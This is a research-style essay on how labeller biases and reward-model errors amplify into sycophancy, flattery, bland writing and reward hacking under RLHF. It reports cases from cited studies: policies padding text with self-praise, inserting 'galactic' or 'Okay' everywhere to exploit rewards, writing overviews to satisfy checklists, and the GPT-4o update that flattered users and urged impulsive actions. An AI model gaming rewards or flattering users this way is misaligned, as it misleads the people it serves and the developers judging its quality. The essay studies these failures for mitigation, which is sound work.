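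Some of the changes may have been real corrections. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what a text reveals about its speaker, reports cases where a language model caught something annotators had missed. Its annotators recorded their own judgement before they saw the model's. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent set of right answers, so they couldn't separate corrections from deference. Tagging themes is also a different task from choosing the better of two texts.

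Experts might be more willing to reject a machine's suggestion than a colleague's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and then gave their own mark. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the suggested mark came from a colleague, and told the others that it came from an AI system.

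The suggested mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The teachers could work out the fair mark from a list showing which answers were correct.

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. The second figure is about 14% larger, and Goulas and colleagues report a 22% difference after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds and locations. When the suggested mark was too lenient, they found no significant difference between suggestions attributed to a colleague and those attributed to an AI.

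The teachers were therefore more willing to let a harsh mark stand when it came from an AI, rather than simply trusting the AI more. This bias would consistently lower students' marks.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as a capable grader. That explanation is uncertain, partly because the researchers measured these perceptions after the teachers had given their marks. They also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, even in the harsh version.

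The suggested mark may have mattered more than its source. Teachers didn't fully correct it even when they thought it came from a colleague. But every teacher saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how close they would have come to the fair mark without one.

Choosing between two replies to someone in crisis is also less clear-cut than marking five answers against a list. When the right answer is uncertain, experts might rely more on a machine's suggestion or more on their own judgement. In the experiment, the effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. How much these groups differ from other teachers is uncertain, but the results give developers little reason to expect that more qualified or technically confident experts will defer less.

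## How does a small bias in the labels become a large change in behaviour?

A bias that looks harmless in the labels can have a large effect on the policy's behaviour, because the reward enters the optimal policy as an exponent. If labellers pick the more flattering of two equally good texts 60% of the time, a policy trained on those choices may flatter in far more than 60% of its texts.

### From 60% of choices to 87% of texts

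Suppose that labellers judge a continuation by its true quality, q(x,y), plus a bonus λ if it has some irrelevant feature, such as flattery. Let f(x,y) be 1 if the continuation has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. If the labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model with enough comparisons learns

r(x,y) = q(x,y) + λ f(x,y)

because nothing in the comparisons separates the bonus from the quality. The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), so π(y|x) is now proportional to

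ρ(y|x) × exp(q(x,y)/β) × exp(λ f(x,y)/β)

The last factor is exp(λ/β) for every text with the feature and 1 for every text without it. The bias therefore multiplies the odds of the feature (the probability that a text has it, divided by the probability that it doesn't) by exp(λ/β).

When two texts are equally good, experts choose the flattering one with probability σ(λ). If that probability is 60%, λ is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Then exp(λ) is 1.5, and steering multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows the result if flattery appears in 10% of the reference model's continuations and is unrelated to their quality.

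| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of texts with flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 87% |

The calculation assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers, that training reaches the optimal policy, and that nobody rescales the reward. Developers often rescale it, as Ziegler and colleagues did. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2, rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1 would halve λ, and at β = 0.1 flattery would reach 46% instead of 87%. If their original standard deviation were below 1, the same rescaling would increase λ and make the bias worse.

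Best-of-n sampling has no β, and when continuations are equally good, the size of the bias doesn't affect which one is selected. With even a tiny bonus for flattery, the best of 16 equally good continuations is flattering unless all 16 lack flattery. If 10% of continuations are flattering, all 16 lack it 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, of the time, so selection raises the rate of flattery from 10% to 81%.

### Why random errors do less damage

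Suppose instead that labellers have no bias but choose at random in 20% of comparisons. A text with a 2-point lead in quality would win 80% of its comparisons instead of 88%, and the reward model would score it about 1.4 points higher than its rival. The better text would still score higher, and equally good texts would still score the same. Training would still improve the writing, but by less at a given β.

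Labels decided by coin toss also dilute a bias. The flattering text would win 58% of the time instead of 60%, and at β = 0.1 its share would reach 74% instead of 87%. Adding such labels is a poor remedy because they also weaken the information about quality.

Random error is a bigger risk when there are few labels. If unbiased labellers compared 100 pairs of equally good texts, with one flattering text in each pair, there is about a 3% chance that they would pick the flattering text at least 60 times. If a reward model learned this chance preference, the policy would learn it too, just as it would a real bias. The same could happen with any of the texts' many other features. With 10,000 comparisons, unbiased labellers would almost always pick the flattering text between 48% and 52% of the time, while a real preference of 60% would stay at about 60%.

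### Does the reward tilt towards agreement?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case. Let p be the share of the reference model's texts that have a feature. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the texts that have it, and m₀ the average over the texts that don't. Under the optimal policy, the share changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀]

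In the flattery example with β = 0.1, p is 0.1 and m₁ is 58 times m₀, so the share of flattering texts rises by 0.77, to 0.87. The factor p(1 − p) keeps the rise small if the reference model almost never shows the behaviour. If only one text in a thousand were flattering, the same bias would raise the share to about 0.05.

Because m₁ and m₀ are averages of exponentials, a few texts with very high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones. Even without the exponentials, the replies labellers usually choose may not have the higher average reward. Suppose labellers choose a reply that agrees with a user's mistake 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. They then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the difference in average reward is the average of the log-odds, 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, so corrections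 have the higher average reward.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour replies that agree with a mistaken user or replies that correct the mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question they generated 64 replies of each kind and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

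As n grew in best-of-n sampling, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. The behaviour therefore moved in the direction the reward favoured, as expected from the theory.

On most of the questions, more optimisation made the replies more truthful, so a reward model can encourage sycophancy on some subjects and truthfulness on others. The experiment tests only the step from reward to behaviour. It used ready-made reward models, and nobody checked whether bias in the comparisons used to train them had made them favour agreement. Earlier evidence that labellers often favour agreement makes this plausible.

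### The pull towards familiar text

Typicality bias, the taste for familiar text, has no single feature that is present or absent, but the same algebra applies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measure familiarity by the text's log-probability under the reference model. Leaving out noise, they write the reward as

r(x,y) = q(x,y) + α log ρ(y|x)

where α is the strength of the bias. Since exp(α log ρ / β) equals ρ to the power α/β, the optimal policy's probabilities are proportional to

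ρ(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(x,y)/β)

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent on ρ is 6. Suppose a passage has three equally good continuations, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their sixth powers are 0.0156, 0.00073 and 0.00006, and rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.95, 0.04 and 0.004. The policy would write the most familiar continuation 19 times out of 20, although it is no better than the other two.

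When one text is clearly better than another, its quality can outweigh the bias toward familiar text. But many stories and jokes are about equally good, and then the bias decides which one is preferred. In the paper's opening illustration, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gives the same one each time, about coffee getting "mugged".

Zhang and colleagues measured α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

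The bias is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its strength is hard to judge because replies with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or organisation. Clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful, so part of α could reflect sound judgement of quality rather than bias.

The team also fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a continuation of 24 tokens, the average is the total divided by 24, so an α of 0.57, taken literally, would give an exponent of 1 + 0.57/(24 × 0.1), or about 1.24. The three probabilities would then become 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. This is a mild narrowing, and longer texts would make it milder. The exponent of 6 illustrates the mechanism, but the measurement doesn't establish that the effect is that strong in practice.

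### Is preference training to blame for the loss of variety?

Models write less varied text after training, but developers usually train them to imitate example answers before using any preferences, so the preferences may not be the cause. More recent work has tried to find which stage of training reduces variety.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Both versions went through imitation, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but their data differed. In the imitation stage, the Think version learned from reasoning written by two other models, while the Instruct version learned from text from a wider range of sources. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs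 differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Imitation removed more variety than DPO in both the Think and Instruct versions. DPO had little effect on Think, which had little variety left, but it substantially reduced the variety of Instruct. A GPT model judged some of the Instruct preference pairs, so that reduction is not reliable evidence about human taste.

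For story writing, 16 outputs from the pretrained model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories, compared with about 2.6 after training. The trained models' stories were more similar even though they used a wider range of words. A language model acting as judge still preferred the trained models' individual stories more than 97% of the time.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured the predictability of short stories from two other model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, using a model from each family to calculate the surprise per token of the other's stories. After imitation, surprise fell by 9% for OLMo-2 and 25% for Zephyr. After DPO, it was 7% and 24% below the starting level, so DPO did not make the stories more predictable to the outside model than imitation had. The DPO stories were more predictable to each family's own trained model, which suggests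 that preference training moved the writing towards a family style.

Training a model to imitate examples can make its writing less varied, even without preference labels. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked models of many sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time". The stories grew more varied with model size among pretrained models, but less varied among instruction-tuned ones. When the researchers trained models themselves, variety fell as they added imitation examples.

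More imitation data had the opposite effect in some of the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four models on people's answers to large social surveys. Three of the models initially repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents did, but with enough data all four came close to the human level. The two results are consistent if a model learns whatever variety its examples contain, since survey answers come from thousands of people and instruction data can be narrow.

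Other studies differ on which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu, who found that imitation preserved variety and DPO reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's stock story about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Typicality bias is therefore one cause of lost variety, and often not the largest. When narrow imitation data is the cause, better examples can restore variety. But as Skobelev and colleagues point out, more comparisons from labellers with the same taste would not correct typicality bias, because the reward model would only learn that taste more accurately.

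### When a higher score means worse writing

A policy can also exploit errors that the reward model introduces, rather than the labellers. Over-optimisation begins when the reward model's score keeps rising but the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving.

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by replacing people with a fixed "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against those. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve had the form

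gold score = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The peak comes where log d = a/b − 1. If a were 1 and b were 0.5, the gold score would peak at about 7 nats and return to its starting level at about 55 nats, while the score from the trained reward model could still be rising.

Larger policies gained less from the training but over-optimised by about the same amount. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. The same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality.

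How far can a policy safely move for a given number of labels? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, if true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average gain is roughly at most

s √(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM))

Here K is the distance from the reference model in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of the compared texts that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K is the square-root rule derived earlier. The limit from M exists because the policy in effect picks the best of the texts that the comparisons cover, and the best draw from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

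In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the team trained much smaller reward models on them. The predicted pattern fitted the results closely, whether or not the labels contained random errors. If the pattern holds more widely, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 extra nats of distance. This may help explain why Ziegler and colleagues gained almost nothing from quadrupling their comparisons.

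These experiments leave out the biases of human labellers, because whatever the gold model scores highly counts as quality. If people favour flattery, a curve based on their choices will also rise as the text becomes more flattering. The quality that developers want could then start to fall while both scores are still rising.

### Writing that explains itself

In *Writing-Zero*, a study from Alibaba, a policy learned to praise its own work. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on creative writing tasks, mostly in Chinese. One run used an ordinary reward model, and another used the team's own method, which is built on a generative reward model. The table compares the two resulting policies with a model that had learned from examples. The paper gives no unit for length.

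| Training | Average length | Length of self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1,872 | 417 |
| Generative reward | 1,292 | 58 |
| Imitation of examples | 1,251 | 125 |

The self-explanation made up 22% of the text under the ordinary reward and 4% under the generative one, assuming the total length includes it. In a related pair of runs, a user asked for a farewell card message to a cat of 15 years. The policy trained on the ordinary reward wrote four versions, then added notes on how they conveyed deep feeling. The policy trained on the generative reward wrote one version but also added notes.

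The model trained on the ordinary reward eventually produced gibberish, but it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, the highest score in the comparison. The team's own evaluation model, which they had fitted to human judgements, gave it 2.83, compared with 3.84 for the model trained on the generative reward.

The ordinary reward model had predicted human choices better, picking the preferred text in 65% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 58% for the generative model. A test on ordinary pairs therefore doesn't show how accurate a reward model will be on the strange texts that a policy finds by searching for high scores.

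Jia and colleagues attribute the padding to a reward model that favours long answers and self-praise. That is plausible, but they changed the training algorithm along with the reward model, so the comparison can't isolate the reward's effect. They also didn't check whether their labellers had preferred self-explanations, so the reward model may have learned a human bias or may have mispredicted what the labellers preferred.

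The starting model also mattered. When both methods began from a model that had already learned from examples, people judged 120 of 166 pairs of texts equal, preferred the generative reward's policy in 28 and the ordinary reward's policy in 18.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and began withdrawing the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

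OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

A modest change in weights could make flattery much more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward takes 0.5 points off a flattering reply and the thumbs signal adds 1 point, multiplied by a weight w. Flattery then loses 0.1 points overall at w = 0.4 and gains 0.1 at w = 0.6. With β = 0.1, a model that flatters in 10% of its replies would flatter in 4% after training with the lower weight and 23% with the higher one.

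The checks before launch relied partly on the same kind of judgement. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake. The company says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and it did not publish a version of the model trained without the thumbs signal. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem more simply to too much focus on short-term feedback. The users who gave this feedback were judging replies to their own messages, as were the people in Anthropic's preference data.

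### What keeps a bias small?

Most small biases don't come to dominate a model's writing, partly because the irrelevant feature may also make the text worse. If flattery lowers the true quality of a text by c points, the odds of flattery change by a factor of exp((λ − c)/β). With λ = 0.405 and β = 0.1, a loss of 0.3 points would limit flattery to 24% of texts instead of 87%, and a loss of 0.5 points would reduce it to 4%. Biases are therefore most dangerous where labellers see little difference in quality, as with two competent stories or two polite replies.

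A reward model may also learn a feature only weakly, perhaps because few comparisons contain it. This reduces the change in behaviour less than we might expect, because halving λ still leaves flattery at 46%, as in the rescaling example.

A larger KL penalty shrinks the wanted improvements along with every bias, because the formula divides both by β. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the penalty limited how far the policy moved from the starting model, but did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

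A policy can also stay within a limit on its distance from the reference model and still show the same habit in nearly everything it writes. Raising flattery from 10% to 87% of texts needs a distance of only about 1.6 nats, and raising it to 100% needs 2.3. Ziegler and colleagues allowed their happiness policy 10 nats.

Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimal policy, so 87% is better treated as the value training moves towards than as a forecast of the result. But stopping early may not limit every bias equally. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, small models and policies kept close to their starting point relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not fix the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

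## Can the biases be found and removed?

Developers can't remove a bias from experts' choices by studying those choices alone, because different combinations of values and errors can produce the same choices.

Suppose that experts pick the flattering one of two equally good texts 60% of the time, so that a reward model gives flattery 0.405 points. Here are two explanations:

- The experts value flattery at 0.405 points and make only random errors.
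- The experts think flattery makes a text 1 point worse, but it sways them by 1.405 points while they read.

Both predict 60%, no matter how many comparisons the experts make. But a developer who wants to give the experts what they value should encourage flattery in one case and discourage it in the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the same behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation,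 so more data wouldn't help.

Scientists often resolve this ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. If p and R fit someone's behaviour, so do −p and −R, which describe a person who wants the opposite and reliably acts against their own wants. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program, so simplicity can't rule out an expert who loves bad writing and always picks good writing by mistake. They also argue, without a full proof, that a realistic account of human error is longer than absurd ones, such as the theory that everything people do is exactly what they want to do.

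Breaking the tie requires a normative assumption, which is a belief about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Observation can't supply this belief, but people make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree. For example, a developer could assume that experts' choices after a warning about flattery reflect their values better than their first choices do. The earlier dialect experiment needed a similar assumption, that labellers judge a tweet better when they know which dialect it is in.

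Outside facts can also help identify biases, but only with an assumption about what the expert was trying to do. If a trial shows that a dose is dangerous, choosing that dose is a mistake, assuming the expert wanted to help the patient. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption. It is much less obvious whether a reader who enjoys a familiar phrase is making a mistake.

### Changing the question

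After the 2019 experiments, OpenAI suggested asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction, instead of choosing between summaries. Labellers may disagree about which fault is worst but still agree that each has found a real one. If one objects to the constable's slur and another to his clumsy dialogue, each can check the other's point. OpenAI had not tested this proposal, but the reward model trained on writers' edits later showed that corrections can be useful labels. Asking narrow questions would not remove the bias towards assertive text described earlier.

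A "can't tell" option could help when a labeller sees no difference in quality. Suppose labellers see no difference in 40% of pairs and pick the flattering text in three quarters of those, but in only half of the other pairs. The flattering text then wins 60% of all comparisons. If labellers answered "can't tell" for every pair in that 40%, and developers dropped those answers, the flattering text would win only half of the rest. But a labeller who doesn't notice the effect of flattery may feel sure of the choice and never use the option.

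Repeated judgements of the same pair show how much agreement is possible. In data that *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used to test automated scorers, raters chose between two statements and had no "equal" option. Two judgements of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time. No scorer could have matched more than 87.1% of the judgements, so one that matched 80.1% was only 7 percentage points below the maximum. Repeating a pair in reverse order would also reveal a habit of picking whichever text comes first. It wouldn't reveal a steady taste for flattery, because a labeller with that taste answers consistently. For the same reason, that taste wouldn't be removed by filtering out inconsistent labellers, a step that changed some verdicts on harm in the PluriHarms data.

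Developers can also try to get people to choose the way the training formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using short clips of a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Most training methods assume that people compare the total points in each clip. People may instead compare regret, which is how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones available. A clip in which the vehicle drives away from its destination to collect a coin may have more points than another clip but also more regret.

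The researchers tried to move people towards each rule. In the table, "yes" means a statistically significant shift.

| Change | People per group | Towards total points | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the total or the regret for each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it on one task, then test on another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

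For the last of these, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either immediate outcomes or good decisions. Even this small change usually improved the reward learned from the choices. But the effects were hard to predict. People who learned to compare totals followed that rule more closely, yet the reward learned from their choices worked worse than the control group's. In a version of the task with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage a third rule shifted choices significantly towards regret and not towards any other rule.

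These groups were small, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to text. A single reply is usually treated as one step, and the difference between the rules mostly disappears when there is only one step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could measure improvement because they had taught everyone the true reward, but nobody knows the true reward for a story. A labeller who has learned a rule also provides less evidence about what they would have valued without it.

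### How many people should judge each text?

Researchers commonly ask one to five people to rate each item in a test set. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that this is often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They simulated different ways of allocating a budget, using real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and other subjective qualities. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind their post, found that for every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough on at least one measure, but almost always with more than ten ratings per item.

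Other work points to similar or higher numbers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) finds that even five to ten ratings per item are not enough for many common measures. Each rater also has habits that carry over from one item to the next. When the simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 for one set of chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for a set of online comments.

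A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings, where ρ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items:

reliability = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Reaching a reliability of 0.75 takes at least 3(1 − ρ)/ρ raters. *PainterBench* (2026) used this rule to decide that 12 people should rate each drawing's creativity. At the level of agreement among the three psychiatrists described earlier, rating active listening this reliably would take 8 psychiatrists, and rating boundaries would take 32.

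These numbers are for evaluating models, and training a reward model may require a different balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item. Korn and Welty found that when only the majority verdict matters, rating more items usually helps more than adding raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that one rating for each of many documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings for half as many. A reward model also learns from many pairs, so random errors on different pairs can cancel out. Single labels on many pairs may therefore work well for training, even though they would hide disagreement that a developer wants to see.

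A majority vote can strengthen a bias that the raters share. If each of 11 people independently has a 60% chance of picking the flattering text, the majority picks it 75% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority verdicts would give flattery about 1.1 points, instead of the 0.4 it would give if trained on individual verdicts.

### Changing one feature at a time

Developers can test for a suspected bias with two texts that differ only in the relevant feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests five features this way: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

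The researchers started with 100 questions per feature and had a language model rewrite an answer to each to add more of the feature. Rewriting can also change other things, so they had the model rewrite the result to remove the feature. They compared these two versions because the model had rewritten both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

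The team tested four reward models and three general language models acting as judges. They measured skew, which is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often the model's preference differs from the human majority's. Across the features, models and people disagreed on 39.4% of pairs.

Reward models disagreed with people most about vagueness and jargon, where they differed on more than half the pairs. They disagreed least about structure, because people also liked lists. People preferred the sycophantic version about 50% of the time, and the reward models were close to that, but the language-model judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human labellers with such a judge could therefore add a bias that the people didn't have.

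Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so the model favoured features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

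This evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that reward models can turn a mild imbalance in the labels into a strong preference, because the team didn't train a second reward model on balanced data. The imbalance also explains the preference for structure and jargon better than the preference for vagueness, since the paper doesn't identify vagueness as something people favoured in the training data.

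To correct the reward models, the researchers took existing comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and used a language model to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models to prefer the chosen answer over the altered one. They mixed in ordinary comparisons to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration, percentage points |
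|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |
| Average | −6.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, a relative drop of about a sixth. The average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The paper gives these reductions as "6.9%" and "10.6%", but both are percentage points, and the second is 10.5 when calculated from the rounded averages. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

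Sycophancy and structure got worse after the correction because the reward models had not overrated either feature. They had favoured sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and structured answers about as often. The new training pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, so they pushed the models further from people's preferences. Developers would do better to compare the reward model's preference for each feature with human judgements first, and correct only the features it overrates.

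The method also judges reward models against the human majority, so if the labellers share a taste for lists, a reward model with the same taste counts as well calibrated. The method can remove bias that a reward model adds to its labels, but a developer can remove a bias that the labellers share only by deciding that the labellers are wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models, so we don't know how much the correction would improve a policy's writing.

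### Penalising new habits as they appear

Correcting a list of known biases leaves the policy free to find others. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, therefore change the reward during training:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent texts and looks for faults in the ones that score well. It can add at most one new penalty, written as a short description of the fault.
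2. A smaller language model checks every new text against all the current penalties.
3. The software subtracts 0.5 points from the reward for each penalty that applies.
4. The software removes a penalty once none of the sampled texts triggers it.

The method was tested on short stories, using a reward model trained on people's preferences between stories. The proxy for true quality was a separate benchmark in which a language model grades stories on 22 criteria.

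| Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, its reward kept rising after its benchmark score began to fall. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy trained with penalties finished with a higher benchmark score than the best version from the run without them, so stopping that run at its best point wouldn't have done as well.

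The results were similar for replies to people in counselling, even though the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements. Trained on that reward alone, the policy evidently learned to exploit it. It came to start about 60% of its replies with "Okay", and its benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 6. Training with penalties gave a final score of 3.80.

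Retraining the reward model didn't stop the policy from exploiting it either. The team added about 15,000 comparisons in which a good reply beat one that had triggered a penalty. The new reward model was about as accurate as before on ordinary pairs (78.6% compared with 78.5%), but the policy exploited it mostly through different habits.

Each penalty reflects the judgement of the model that writes it. For stories, the penalties covered excessive length, sentimental endings that go on too long and villains who reform at once. Many readers would agree that these are faults. But another penalised a late twist that reveals hidden heroism, which could be the best part of some stories. The instructions also gave the model examples of what to look for, including padding and formulaic openings, so it didn't find all these faults on its own.

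In counselling, the penalties can override the judgement of the psychologists who supplied the labels. One penalty applies when a counsellor offers an observation but invites the person to correct it. Some psychologists might consider this good practice, and Baldo and colleagues don't report asking them about it. Human experts could review each new penalty before it takes effect, but this would slow down a process designed to run without interrupting training.

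The language model GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmarks, so the policy with penalties could have scored higher just for avoiding what GLM 5.2 tends to mark down. To check this for counselling, the team had two other language models grade the same conversations. Near the end of training, the policy with penalties led by 0.45 points in GLM 5.2's grades and by 0.46 and 0.64 in the others', so a bias specific to GLM 5.2 is unlikely to explain the lead. The team reports no such check for stories, and no human readers graded either set of results.

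### Can a rubric replace the choice?

Developers can ask experts to write down what a good text should contain instead of asking which text they prefer. A language model checks each text against this rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the text meets. A criterion such as "gives the maximum daily dose" offers no credit for a confident tone or for agreeing with the user. Anyone can also read the rubric and object to it, which is much harder with a reward model's weights.

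*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes the most direct comparison with preference rewards and concludes that checklists work better. But language models wrote the checklists, so the paper doesn't show that experts' rubrics beat rewards trained on experts' choices. In early runs, the policy also learned to write overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself, apparently because an overview could satisfy the checklist.

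In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about experts. They collected 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers, and had three doctors choose between each pair. Any two doctors agreed about 70% of the time, but doctors agreed with the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric for each question, and doctors revised it until two of them approved. The team trained a small language model using either the drafts or the revised rubrics.

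| Rubrics used in training | All health questions | Hard health questions | Medical safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 5.2 | 66.1 |
| Machine drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 85.3 |
| Revised by doctors | 51.0 | 22.9 | 81.7 |

The doctors' revisions added about four points on health questions overall, but the machine drafts produced most of the gain on hard questions and did better on safety and ethics. The drafts also relied on expert judgement, because GPT-5.1 had seen which answer the doctors preferred. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a preference reward on the same doctors' choices, so they couldn't test whether writing a rubric makes better use of the doctors' expertise.

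A rubric can also bring back a bias towards length. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, with a strong language model checking its answers against rubrics. Three other language models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers to 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but the original model's answers to 78.4% when they didn't.

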